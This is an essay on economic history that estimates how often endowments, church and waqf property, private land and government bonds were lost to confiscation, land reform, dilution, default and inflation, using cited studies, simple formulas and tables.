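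Not all of these losses were final. Wuzong died in 846, and his successor let monasteries rebuild. The Roman emperor Julian gave temples back their land in the early 360s, but his successors took it again within a few years. Many other Roman endowments held money to pay for games or gifts of food, and inflation in the 3rd century had probably ruined most of them before any emperor tried to seize them.

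The German churches did best out of the exchange. German states still pay them more than €500 million a year, partly to meet obligations that go back to 1803.

### Whether sacred status protected waqfs

Kuran argues that waqfs made rulers' promises to leave land alone harder to break, because rulers hesitated to seize sacred property. Early Islamic rulers paid their high officials mainly in land grants, and an official who fell from favour could lose everything. A ruler's promise not to take the land back meant little, since he could break it whenever he ran short of money. Once the land was in a waqf, a ruler who took it risked looking impious, even if the income mostly paid a salary to the founder's son.

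Rulers had their own reasons to accept this. Founders paid for services that people might otherwise have expected from the state. Sultans and their relatives also founded waqfs, which were likely to be safer than their private property if the dynasty fell. Economists call this arrangement a credible commitment device because it limits what a ruler can later do, which gives others a reason to trust him.

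The pattern of waqf founding fits this account. In 18th-century Turkey, 80–90% of founders belonged to the ruling class, which had the most to lose. In Istanbul deeds from 1453 to 1923, Adıgüzel and Kuran found that vulnerable groups, such as converts to Islam, were especially likely to use waqfs to shelter wealth. In 17th-century Bursa, where expropriation was rare and officials' estates normally went to their heirs, few of the new waqfs were family waqfs. Protection usually meant sharing some of the wealth, since only 7% of the foundations in one 18th-century sample gave nothing to anyone outside the founder's family.

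Rulers who ignored the rule often failed. In the 970s the Fatimid caliph al-Mu'izz ordered that all waqf assets in Egypt go to the treasury, which then sold the right to collect their income for 1.5 million dirhams. According to IslamicMarkets' *Centralization of the Waqf System*, revenue fell so far that even mosques went without proper maintenance, and central control collapsed in the following century. In the 250 years before 1517, at least six of Egypt's Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. Mehmed II seized hundreds of waqf villages, and anger at the seizures influenced the struggle to succeed him.

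All this suggests that waqfs were safer than private property, as Kuran concludes. We don't know how much safer, because nobody has compared rates of loss for the two in the same place and period. Chroniclers may also have recorded rulers' failed attempts to seize waqfs, which made the rulers look weak or impious, more often than quiet thefts by managers. By one contemporary account, corrupt managers in 14th-century Shiraz had taken over practically all the assets of the city's 500 waqfs.

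Kuran blames the later seizures on the rigidity of waqfs. Managers had to follow deeds that no longer made sense, so they bent the rules, which made corruption normal. The public lost respect for waqfs, and governments found them easier to seize. He suggests that if waqfs had been corporations, free to change their purposes, they might have become strong enough to block seizures.

The English monasteries are evidence against that suggestion. They were corporations that managed their land firmly, yet they lost all of it nearly three centuries before Mahmud set up his ministry. Heldring and colleagues found that only 13% of a sample of 2,136 monastic tenancies were perpetual leases at a fixed rent, compared with about a third of all land in England, which suggests that monks bargained harder than other landlords. The timing in Istanbul also points to force, since Mahmud took control of the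 waqfs in the same year that he killed thousands of janissaries, the soldiers most able to resist him.

### What came before a seizure

Endowments rarely gave up land, so their share of a country tended to grow. Suppose that each year donors endow 0.1% of the land that is still in other hands, and that none of it is ever sold. After t years the endowed share of all land is

S = 1 − exp(−0.001t)

which is 10% after a century and 33% after 400 years. Much of this land paid reduced taxes or none, so the government's income shrank as the endowments grew. In Egypt founders registered more than twice as many new waqfs in the 18th century as in the 17th.

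Owning a large share of the land made religious bodies tempting targets, but it does not explain when their property was seized. In England, the mortmain laws of 1279 and 1290 had stopped most gifts to monasteries about 250 years before Henry VIII seized their property. The French Church lost its land even though it held no more than a tenth of the country's total.

In nearly every case, the government was short of money. Henry VIII had a war, the French had their debts, Mahmud had a new army to pay, and Spain was fighting a civil war. But governments were short of money in most decades. The French monarchy defaulted on parts of its debt several times in the 18th century without ordering a general sale of Church land. A shortage threatened endowments when something had also weakened the old reasons for restraint. Henry had broken with Rome, and the French deputies were abolishing the feudal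 order. Kuran notes that seizures in the Islamic world came especially after conquests and changes of dynasty.

England's monasteries had defenders. Nearly thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords, and in 1536 tens of thousands of people in the north joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rising partly meant to save the monasteries. Henry VIII made promises and the rebels went home, but he later executed their leaders and closed the remaining houses. Egypt's judges had no army, but they were more successful in defending waqf property because Mamluk rulers needed their approval to make a confiscation look lawful. These cases suggest that a few defenders whose support the ruler needs for his own authority protect property better than many sympathisers.

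These conditions come from cases that ended in seizure and may have been just as common where no property was seized, so property that escaped is a useful check. Henry left the bishops most of their land in the 1530s, and as head of the Church he needed them to run it. The chantries Act of 1547 exempted the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, which trained the clergy and royal officials.

When Sultan Selim I conquered Egypt in 1517, he confirmed even the endowments of al-Ghuri, the sultan he had just defeated. By one account, a single line of Mamluk rulers had turned 10/24 of the country into waqfs. IslamicMarkets' *Egyptian Waqfs Under the Ottomans* explains that the whole religious establishment lived on waqf posts, and that the Ottomans, who had to govern from a distance, could not risk alienating it. The wealth was large, untaxed and held by a defeated enemy, but it survived because the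 people who depended on it were useful to the new ruler.

Süleyman the Magnificent's wife endowed the Haseki Sultan waqf in Jerusalem in 1552. It owned 26 villages and fed the poor from a huge soup kitchen. By the 18th century, some of the city's richest families and an Ottoman governor were drawing income from it. Kuran reports that the government in Istanbul repeatedly tried to trim the list of beneficiaries, but the managers added upper-class names again after every attempt. This was a large departure from the waqf's purpose, but it also gave powerful people a reason to keep the waqf going.

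Some owners kept their property by paying for it. In the late 1560s Selim II declared the estates of Christian monasteries in the Balkans to be state property and then let the monks buy them back. The monasteries of Mount Athos raised the money and kept their land. They still exist, though Romania took the estates they held in that country in 1863, and Greece took much of their remaining land outside the peninsula in the 1920s.

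### How long the buyers kept the land

Once a government had sold the property, even later governments that favoured the Church gave it back less often than the former owners had hoped.

| Property sold | Next regime friendly to the former owners | Years between | What happened to the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, from 1536 | Mary I, 1553 | 17 | Kept their land |
| English bishops' and cathedral lands, from 1646 | Charles II, 1660 | 14 | Lost their titles, though many obtained leases |
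| French church lands, from 1790 | Louis XVIII, 1814 | 24 | Kept their land |
| Mexican church property, from 1856 | Emperor Maximilian, 1864 | 8 | Kept it if an official review found the sale lawful |

Mary I, a devout Catholic, wanted the monasteries back. But many members of her Parliament owned monastic land, and they would not restore the Pope's authority until he agreed to let owners keep such land. Mary could refound only a few houses, mainly with property the Crown still held, and her sister Elizabeth closed them again in 1559. In France, the Pope promised in 1801 not to disturb the buyers of confiscated church land, and the royal charter of 1814 guaranteed their titles.

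The bishops got their lands back, although the buyers had held them for almost as long as Mary's subjects had held the monasteries. There were fewer buyers, many of them had supported the losing side in the civil war, and the bishops returned to power along with the king. In France there were hundreds of thousands of buyers, and evicting them would have risked another revolution. The number and position of the new owners seem to have mattered more than how long they had held the land.

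Property was easier to return when the state had kept it. Bayezid II could give back the waqf villages because his father had made them state land instead of selling them to a new class of owners.

Some buyers' families did very well over longer periods. The Heskeths of Lancashire leased land from Chester Abbey before the dissolution, and in 1561 they bought a manor that had recently belonged to another religious house. By the mid-17th century they had opened a coal mine with their neighbours, and in 1761 the head of the family became a baronet. Because of survivorship bias, the Heskeths are a poor guide to the average buyer.

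Evidence from whole parishes is better. Heldring and colleagues compared about 15,000 parishes and found that those with former monastic land were 35% more likely to be home to gentry and had 33% fewer Catholics in the 18th century. They did not test whether buyers discouraged Catholicism to protect their titles, but we would expect this pattern if people living on former monastic land had reason to fear the monks' return.

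## Private land and family fortunes through conquest, revolution and reform

The gentry who bought monastic land held it as private owners, with no sacred status to protect it. But private owners had heirs, who could marry well, find work and sometimes buy back what the family had lost. Surveys, deeds and land-reform statistics show what happened to the land, while censuses and tax rolls show what happened to the families, including those that lost their land.

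### Conquest and revolution

William the Conqueror's officials compiled Domesday Book in 1086, twenty years after he took England. For most estates, they recorded who held the land then and who had held it when Edward the Confessor died in January 1066. By value, English lay landowners kept only about 5% of the country. Fewer than 200 great lords, nearly all from across the Channel, replaced several thousand thegns, the landed class of the old kingdom. The rate of loss was −ln(0.05)/20, or about 15% a year. Some former owners stayed on as tenants of the new lords, but their number is unknown because the clerks did not name every tenant.

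Bishoprics and abbeys did much better. They held about a quarter of the land in 1086, roughly as much as before the Conquest, because William replaced the bishops but left the land with the office. But in the 1530s Henry VIII took the monasteries' land and left most private owners alone. A landowner in 1050 could not have known whether church or private title would prove safer.

No invader has replaced England's landowners since 1066. One conquest in 960 years is a rate of about 0.1% a year, but that figure depends on starting in 1066 and on choosing England. In Ireland, Catholics owned about 59% of the land in 1641 and 14% in 1703, after two rounds of war and confiscation. Their holdings shrank by an average of 2.3% a year over those six decades.

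Lenin's government issued its Decree on Land the day after it seized power in 1917. The decree abolished landlords' ownership at once, without compensation, and put their estates under local committees and soviets. A peasant mandate attached to it ended private ownership of land, so that nobody could sell, let or mortgage it. Russian nobles had already sold about two-fifths of their land between 1877 and 1914, but spreading their wealth across several kinds of asset helped only if some of it was abroad. The new government nationalised the banks within weeks and repudiated the state's debts in February 1918, so nobles who had put the money into Russian banks or government bonds lost much of that too.

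China's Communist government passed its land law in 1950, and by the end of 1952 it had redistributed about 43% of the country's farmland. The law entitled landlords' families to a share like everyone else's, but the campaign killed many landlords, perhaps one or two million. Peasants received titles of their own, but most lost them after about five years, when the government pushed nearly all farms into collectives in 1955 and 1956. In *On unstable ground*, the political scientist Michael Albertus describes collectivization as one of the largest experiments of its kind, with some 430 million people in collectives.

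### Reforms that paid the owners

Japan and Taiwan paid landlords for their land, but the form of payment mattered as much as the price. In 1946, under American occupation, Japan passed a law that made absentee landlords sell all their tenanted land to the state. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of tenanted land in most of the country. The state resold the land to the tenants, and the share of farmland under tenancy fell from 46% to about 10%.

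The Japanese government set the price at 1945 levels and paid largely in long-term bonds. Wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold by 1949, leaving a fixed sum with less than 2% of its buying power. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the landlords had received just compensation, though the government agreed in 1965 to pay them more. A register of titles would record these transfers as sales, but in real terms they came close to expropriation without payment.

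Taiwan's law of 1953 let landlords keep about three hectares of average rice land. The government paid 2.5 times the yearly value of the main crop for the rest, with 70% in bonds and 30% in shares of four state companies. The bonds paid out in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, which protected their value from inflation. Taiwan had capped rents at 37.5% of the harvest in 1949, so the price equalled only 6.7 years' rent (2.5/0.375). Henry VIII's buyers had paid 20 years' income for monastic manors. Many small landlords soon sold their shares cheaply, while a few large families kept theirs and became industrialists.

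In both countries, the people who ordered the reform did not depend on local landlords. The Americans had no ties to Japan's landowners, and Taiwan's rulers had arrived from the mainland only a few years earlier and owned little land on the island.

### How often land reform came

Cross-country datasets give some idea of how common such reforms were, but they count different things. *Land Reform in Latin America* (Kay, 2019) reports that Albertus counts a reform as redistribution only if the state took private land for less than full compensation and gave it to the land-poor. By that standard, *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (2015), a chapter of Albertus's book on land reform, lists 54 episodes in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. With Latin America included, more than a third of the world's countries had at least one episode in about a century. If we take the share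 as exactly a third and the period as 100 years, the chance that a country had its first redistribution in a given year was −ln(2/3)/100, or about 0.4%.

Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubaşoğlu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, recorded 372 major enactments in 165 countries. Their purposes included consolidating rural land, privatising state farms and returning land to former owners, so not all were takings (Bhattacharya, 2020, *Land and Macroeconomics*). Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, separated 37 state-oriented reforms, which relied on expropriation, collectivisation and allocation by officials, from 86 that protected property rights and worked through voluntary transfers.

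| Dataset | Countries | Years | Events | Events per country per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, all major enactments | 165 | 1900–2010 | 372 | 2.0% |
| Bagnall, all reforms | 101 | 1945–2020 | 123 | 1.6% |
| Bagnall, state-oriented reforms only | 101 | 1945–2020 | 37 | 0.5% |

Bagnall's figure for state-oriented reforms is close to the 0.4% from Albertus's count, although the two researchers studied different countries and periods. Many of the countries Bagnall covered were still colonies in 1945, so the rate after independence was probably higher than 0.5%.

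A land reform did not necessarily take everything an owner had, so the risk to a given hectare was lower than the risk of a reform. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites Albertus's estimate that Latin American governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008. The region has roughly 700 million hectares of farmland and pasture. If all of it had been private and no hectare was taken twice, the rate of loss would be −ln(1 − 128/700)/78, or about 0.26% a year. The rate was much higher in Mexico, where Kay puts the land distributed at around half the country's arable total. The Mexican programme ran from 1917 to 1992, which implies a loss of about 0.9% a year.

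Official totals may also exaggerate what landowners lost. Kay doubts Albertus's claim that Venezuela has had the largest redistribution in the Western Hemisphere, because it seems to count the settlement of state-owned land as redistribution. In Venezuela's 1997 census, decades after its first big reform, the largest 5% of landowners still held 75% of the land.

Reforms also came in waves, one in the 1960s and 1970s and another in the 1990s according to Bagnall, so countries are not fully independent observations. The reforms' common features were mostly political. More than 80% of the redistributions in *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* happened where the ruling group had split from the landed elite and few institutions could restrain it. The pattern held when Albertus compared country-years with and without redistribution. Similarly, church and waqf land was safest where rulers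 needed the people who lived on it.

Taking land repeatedly seems to have harmed the countries that did it. *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change* (Mitra, Shifa and colleagues, 2026) found that redistribution greatly reduced farm output per hectare, and that the damage grew with each further round. Japan and Taiwan industrialised quickly after their reforms, but as Albertus notes, their governments also gave the new owners generous subsidies. Lower output gives governments a reason not to redistribute land, though a ruler worried about losing power next year may not care much about harvests in ten years.

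### What came back after 1989

After communist governments fell in eastern Europe, some families recovered land they had lost forty or fifty years earlier. How much they recovered depended on the country and the cut-off date in its law.

| Country | What former owners or their heirs could recover |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Land held before the Soviet annexation of 1940, or compensation |
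| Bulgaria | Farmland held before collectivisation |
| Czechoslovakia | Property that the state took after February 1948 |
| Romania | At first up to 10 hectares of farmland per family, later more |
| Hungary | Vouchers for part of the value, which holders could use at land auctions |
| Eastern Germany | Much of what the East German state took, but not estates broken up under Soviet occupation in 1945–49 |
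| Poland | No general law on restitution |
| Russia | Nothing for the landowners of 1917 |

The Czechoslovak cut-off left out the roughly three million Germans the country had expelled after the war. In eastern Germany, large landowners could buy some land back cheaply, but the courts upheld the decision not to return their estates.

Even families who got all their land back had missed decades of income. Discounted at 5% a year, an asset returned after 40 years is worth only 14% (1.05^−40) of its value on the day the state took it. The returned land was often split among heirs, because one owner in 1950 might have a dozen by 1992.

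### Families that lost their property

Records of families give a different impression from records of property titles. Barone and Mocetti followed Florentine families for almost six centuries, and other researchers studied families after the Chinese revolution and the American Civil War.

In 1427, Florence was short of money after its wars with Milan and surveyed the property of every household. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey to those in the city's 2011 tax records. They had no family trees, so they used each surname's average earnings and wealth in 1427 to predict the earnings and wealth of people with that surname in 2011. About 800 surnames matched, covering some 52,000 taxpayers.

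The elasticity for earnings was about 0.04, so if families with one surname earned twice as much as those with another in 1427, their modern namesakes earned about 2.8% more in 2011. The elasticity for wealth, estimated from real-estate income, was 0.02 to 0.03. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 would have about 12% more wealth than descendants of one at the 10th percentile. For earnings, the difference would be 5%.

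These effects are small but unlikely to be chance. Barone and Mocetti reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave an elasticity as high as the real one. Giving more weight to rare or typically Florentine names, which are better evidence of kinship, raised the estimates slightly. But they found modern taxpayers for just under half the surnames in the 1427 survey. Matched and unmatched names differed little in wealth, though Barone and Mocetti accept that they cannot rule out bias from families that died out or left.

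The small size of the effect matters more to an owner than its existence. If 2–3% of a wealth gap remained after 584 years, the gap closed by an average of 0.6–0.7% a year, with a half-life of 100 to 120 years. The actual pace was less even, because families moved up and down much less in the 15th century than today, according to Barone and Mocetti. Errors in matching people to ancestors also make the gap seem to close faster than it did.

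*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, used archival records and modern census and survey data to compare the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary rural elite, the landlords and rich peasants, with those of other households. Land reform and the Cultural Revolution had eliminated the elite's advantage in the generation in between, but the elite's grandchildren earned 16% more than others and had over 11% more years of schooling. None of them had inherited their grandparents' land, because the state had never returned it.

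Slaveholders in the American South also lost wealth when the people they had held as property were freed. About half of white Southerners' wealth in 1860 was in enslaved people. Outside Washington, D.C., slaveholders received no compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) used census records to compare families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people.

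Ager and colleagues could match only 32% of slaveholders in the official list to the main census, so they also used surnames to identify likely slaveholders. Among the richest 5% or so of households, those with surnames common among slaveholders had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than households with other surnames that had been equally rich. After allowing for failed matches, they estimated that 80% of the households with slaveholding surnames had held slaves, against 40% of the rest. Dividing the 15% gap by that 40-point difference suggests that slaveholders ended up with about 38% less wealth than people who had been equally rich but had held no slaves.

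By 1900 the gap between the sons had closed, and by 1940 the grandsons of likely slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school. In the published article of the same title, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) conclude a little more cautiously that the sons recovered almost entirely and that the grandsons converged with their peers, rather than overtaking them as in the draft.

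The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the result for sons is based on what men in the same occupation and area typically owned that year. Two farmers in one county are assigned the same figure even if one owned ten times as much land. The same method did show the fathers' losses, which suggests it would have detected a large gap among the sons, but it could have missed a smaller one.

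### Why families recovered when titles did not

Unlike Chinese landlords, most Southern slaveholders kept their land. Proposals to break up the large estates had failed by 1866. Planters also kept enough political influence to help pass laws that restricted where freed people could work and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops. Their recovery therefore came partly from the land they had kept and from their power to make it profitable.

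Marriage and other connections mattered too. Ager and colleagues found that slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less than their own. Such ties could bring capital for a new business or a white-collar job. Inherited skill seems to explain less of the recovery, because the study compared families that had been equally rich before the war, and slaveholders' sons recovered even in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers. Ager and colleagues could not isolate the exact cause.

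They also cite a study of an 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave out land it had taken from the Cherokee. Winners did not pass their extra wealth on to their children. If this holds generally, property without the connections and habits of an established family may disappear within a generation, while families that have them can rebuild with little property.

Alesina and colleagues reached a similar view of China. They found evidence that families had handed down knowledge, skills and attitudes to work, and that kinship ties had survived the revolution. In Florence, inherited occupations explained some of the persistence. A person was more likely to be a lawyer, banker, doctor, pharmacist or goldsmith if many people with the same surname had done that work in 1427.

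All these routes require someone in the family to earn a living or to be worth marrying or hiring, so they would not help an heir who lived entirely on rents and could not work. Such an heir's prospects depend on whether the title to the property survives and how much it pays, so the survival of dynasties is poor evidence about whether rentiers are safe. None of these studies separates families that lived only on property from those that also worked, which would be the most useful comparison.

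### Dilution without seizure

An owner can keep every acre and still lose most of his place in the economy. If his wealth grows at h a year while total wealth grows at g, his share after t years is

share = starting share × exp(−(g − h)t)

Suppose that total wealth grows by 2% a year and an owner spends all his income, so that his capital stays the same. His share of the total halves in 35 years and falls by nine-tenths in 115, though he may live very well all this time. If he earns 5% on his capital, he has to reinvest 40% of his income to keep his share from falling.

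While former slaveholders in the American South were catching up with their white neighbours, the whole region was falling behind the North. Ager and colleagues found that in 1870 Southern households held at least 50% less wealth than Northern households that had been at the same point in the national distribution in 1860. Around a quarter of that gap remained among the sons in 1900, and a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this persistence to faster growth in Northern industry and a slump in Southern farming.

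Landed aristocracies are the best-known example of dilution. Before industrialisation they owned most of the capital in Europe, and in many countries they controlled the government. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor economic force, even in countries where nobody seized their estates. One argument is that economic growth explains most of this decline.

Industry created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which could return more than land and expand much faster. Landowners could not buy a share of every firm, because many of the best started small, grew out of their own profits and never needed outside money. Nor could they capture the gains through higher rents, because a landlord could roughly predict what a wheat field would yield but knew far less than a mill owner about what the mill would earn. Landowners who did invest in the new firms often had little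 say in running them. Some of each year's gains therefore went to newcomers, who reinvested them, and the old owners' share of total wealth shrank a little with every round of growth.

The last step is correct, but its importance depends on how much leaks. Suppose that the old owners start with everything and that a fraction L of the gains on their capital goes to newcomers or on the owners' own spending. Once the economy has grown by a factor of G, their share is

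share = G^(−L)

| Share of gains that leaks away (L) | Owners' share after tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth | Growth needed to halve their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | About 10^30 times |
| 10% | 79% | 63% | About 1,000 times |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 4 times |

A leak of 1% would hardly matter on any historical timescale, but one of 50% would end an aristocracy's dominance within a century of industrial growth. The formula depends on total growth rather than elapsed time, so a faster-growing economy dilutes its old owners sooner. The argument requires that aristocrats lost or spent a large part of their gains, and Britain is a good place to check this.

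### What happened to British landowners

Britain industrialised first and never had a general seizure of estates. By Thomas Piketty's estimates, farmland fell from more than half of national wealth in 1700 to less than a tenth by 1910, while the economy grew about twentyfold. With a fall of at least fivefold in farmland's share, the formula gives an L of at least ln(5)/ln(20), or about 0.54, so more than half of the gains went to assets other than farmland.

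That figure covers only farmland, however, and many landowners also collected royalties on coal, ground rents from growing towns and dividends from canals and railways. Industrial growth reduced their share of the country's wealth but raised their rents, and they were still doing well a century after the first factories. A government survey in the 1870s showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and until around 1880 landowners made up about half of the country's richest people.

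Falling rents did more visible damage. From the late 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, and by the mid-1890s farm rents in England had fallen by about a quarter on average, and by more in the wheat-growing counties. Consumer prices fell by roughly as much, so a typical rent still bought about what it had before. But the economy grew by some 40% in real terms over the same two decades, which cut such a landlord's share of it by about 30%. Landlords with debts fared worse, because their mortgage interest and the allowances they owed to widows and younger children were fixed in money terms while their rents fell.

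Missed investment made this worse, partly because of the law. Perhaps half of England's land was under strict settlements, which gave the current head of the family only a life interest and made it hard for him to sell. The settlements protected the estate from a spendthrift heir but kept the family's money in farmland. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let such owners sell and have trustees invest the proceeds, but by then grain prices were already falling. Families who owned land in London or above coal were diversified by luck. The Grosvenors, Dukes of Westminster, are still among the richest people in Britain, but a family with a few thousand acres of Essex wheat was much more typical.

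Landowners sold large amounts of land, especially after the First World War. By a traditional estimate, a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, although later historians have argued for a much lower figure. Farmers owned about 11% of the farmland in England and Wales in 1914 and 36% in 1927, and many of the buyers were the sellers' tenants. Land prices were high in 1919 and then slumped, so an owner who sold that year and invested the money well did better than one who kept the land. In Ireland, the state organised the sales. Under an Act of 1903, it lent tenants the purchase price and paid landlords a 12% bonus on top, far better terms than landlords received in Japan or Taiwan.

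Taxes came late. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8%, and raised it repeatedly. If an estate passed to an heir every 30 years, the top rates were equivalent to the following yearly losses:

| From | Top rate of estate duty | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1910 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1919 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1949 | 80% | 5.4% |

Few families paid that much. The top rates applied only to the largest estates, farmland later received a discount, and owners could avoid the duty by giving property away well before they died. The rate before 1910 was too low to explain landowners' decline up to then. From 1919, though, a large estate taxed in full could lose more to the duty than to any of the other causes.

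Landowners had dominated Parliament when they dominated the economy. The growth of industrial towns added to the pressure for a wider vote, which came in 1867 and 1884, and the House of Lords lost its veto in 1911 after it rejected a budget that taxed land and large fortunes. Dilution weakened the landowners' hold on Parliament, which could then tax them heavily. An estimate that treats dilution and expropriation as separate risks would miss this link.

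Britain's landed families kept their land far better than the position that once came with it. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England, but all the farmland in the country is now worth only a few per cent of national wealth.

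## Payment records of government bonds: default and inflation

A government bond entitles its owner to fixed sums on fixed dates, so anyone can check whether the government paid. Newspapers and stock exchanges recorded missed payments at the time, which makes bonds the best documented long-lived claims. But a list of missed payments covers only part of the risk, because a government can also pay every instalment in full with money that has lost value to inflation.

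### Two centuries of default

*Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest count of what lenders lost. It covers 327 agreements since 1815 in which governments in difficulty renegotiated their debts to private foreign lenders. These agreements belong to 205 default spells, each of which starts when a government misses a payment or worsens the terms and ends once a new agreement has held for two years.

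Governments often delay repayment instead of reducing the sum they owe, so the lenders' loss takes some working out. The study uses this formula for the haircut:

haircut = 1 − (present value of the new payments / present value of the old payments)

Suppose a government owes $100 in ten years and $6 of interest a year until then, and its lenders agree to wait twenty years and accept $4 a year instead. They will still get their $100, but at a discount rate of 10% the old payments were worth $75 and the new ones are worth $49, so the lenders take a loss, or haircut, of 35%. About half of the 327 agreements only postponed repayment, yet the median haircut was 38%.

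Many governments needed several agreements before they could pay reliably again. Brazil's lenders accepted six during the debt crisis that began in the 1980s. The haircuts ranged from −9% (a gain for the lenders) to 29%, but over 13 years the lenders lost 47% in total. Across all 205 default spells, the average loss was 46%, and it was almost the same for bonds before 1970, for the bank loans of the 1970s and 1980s, and for bonds since 1998.

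Someone who lent to only one country could not count on the average. Lenders lost 17% or less in a quarter of the spells, and at least 79% in another quarter.

In ten cases the lenders lost everything. Nine of them followed a revolution, a foreign intervention, an annexation or the break-up of an empire. Ferdinand VII of Spain refused to repay what the liberals had borrowed before a French army restored his absolute power in 1823, and Mexico's republicans disowned Emperor Maximilian's debts. Both regarded the debts as their enemies'.

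Partial defaults were much more frequent. NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* counts seven by Greece since 1826, four by Russia and ten by Mexico, or about one every 19 years in Mexico's case. All borrowing countries together have spent about 18% of the time since 1820 in default. If that share is roughly stable, the chance that a government which is paying its debts will default in a given year is

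r = 0.18 / (0.82 × D)

where D is the average length of a default in years. Graf von Luckner and colleagues put D at well over 20 before 1870 and about 8 since 1970. With D at 20 the rate is 1.1% a year, and with D at 8 it is 2.7%. At a rate of 2% and an average haircut of 46%, lenders would lose about 0.9% of their capital a year.

### How lenders made money anyway

*Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, by Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch, calculates what investors earned net of these losses. It uses 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency bonds that up to 91 countries issued in London and New York between 1815 and 2016. The NBER reports that an early version put the average return on a global portfolio at 6.77% a year after inflation, about the same as shares. The published version puts it at more than 6%, which is 3 to 4 percentage points above the return on British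 or American government bonds.

This is because risky governments had to offer high interest. An investor who spreads money evenly over twenty countries, each with a 2% yearly chance of default and a haircut of 46%, loses 0.9% of the portfolio to defaults in an average year. If the bonds pay 4 percentage points more than a safe bond, the investor still earns about 3 points more than the safe bond after those losses. An investor who holds the bonds of only one of these countries has the same average return, but has a one-in-three chance of at least one default within twenty years and could lose most of the money.

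Spreading money across countries did not remove the risk, because defaults came in waves. In the 1820s, 1870s, 1930s and 1980s, more than 30% of the world's debtors defaulted. If 30% of a portfolio takes a 46% haircut, the whole portfolio loses 14%, which wipes out three and a half years of extra interest. Lenders also did unusually badly between the world wars.

The 6.77% return assumes that investors reinvest all their interest in bonds. If an endowment or a rentier spends all the interest instead, the fund slowly shrinks, because part of that interest is needed to replace capital lost to defaults. With losses of 0.9% a year, about half the capital would be gone in 75 years, even without inflation.

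The data also come from two cities that had no enemy occupation or revolution in those two centuries. An investor who kept the same foreign bonds in a Petrograd bank in 1917 would have been much more likely to lose them.

### Debts to a government's own citizens

These figures leave out most public debt. In the 64 countries with long records, domestic debt made up almost two-thirds of the total. Defaults on it are harder to trace because domestic lenders had fewer organisations to publicise their losses and often had to sue in the borrower's own courts.

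*A Journey in the History of Sovereign Defaults on Domestic-Law Public Debt* (Erce, Mallucci and Picarelli, 2022) records 134 defaults and restructurings of domestic-law debt in 52 countries between 1980 and 2018. Over that period these defaults became larger and more frequent than defaults on foreign-law debt. Governments usually settled them faster, by delaying repayment or changing the interest. They rarely reduced the face value, but lenders still lost a good deal in present value.

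The 134 events in 39 years, spread over some 190 countries, come to 1.8% a year. This is close to the 2% for foreign debt, but the two rates are not quite comparable, because a country that restructured the same debt twice may count twice. The 1.8% also leaves out the easiest way for a government to escape a debt in its own currency, which is printing money.

### What inflation does to a fixed payment

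If prices rise at a rate i each year, the share of a fixed payment's buying power that remains after t years is

V = (1 + i)^(−t)

| Inflation per year | Left after 25 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 70 |
| 3% | 48% | 23% | 5% | 23 |
| 5% | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 14 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.007% | 7 |

Over a century, inflation of 3% a year costs lenders more than two average defaults in a row, even though it seems mild to most people who live through it. Two such defaults would leave lenders with 29% of their money.

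Lenders who expect inflation can protect themselves by demanding higher interest. If a bond pays 5% a year and prices rise by 3%, an owner who reinvests three-fifths of the interest preserves the fund's buying power. The large losses fell on people who bought at low interest rates and did not expect inflation. British prices were lower in 1900 than in 1800, so a family that bought bonds paying less than 3% was acting reasonably.

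### British consols

Consols were Britain's standard perpetual bonds. The government created them in the early 1750s by combining several older debts into one that paid 3%. They descended from a 1715 issue, which *An Institutional Investor in 18th-Century Britain* (Velde 2025) identifies as the first of its type. Owners could never demand the principal, but Parliament could repay it at face value.

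This right was worth a lot to the government because, when market interest rates fell, it could offer owners a choice between repayment and a lower rate. George Goschen, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, did this in 1888. Owners who did not ask for their £100 back received 2.75% until 1903 and 2.5% after that. Owners had no matching right to a higher rate when market rates rose.

On 27 March 2015 the UK government announced in *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015) that it would redeem its last four undated bonds in full that July. By then, according to the UK Debt Management Office, only £161.2 million of the 2.5% consols remained. The Gazette's *Redemption of 2½% Consolidated Stock* (2015) gives the final interest payment as £0.625 per £100, the ordinary amount for one quarter.

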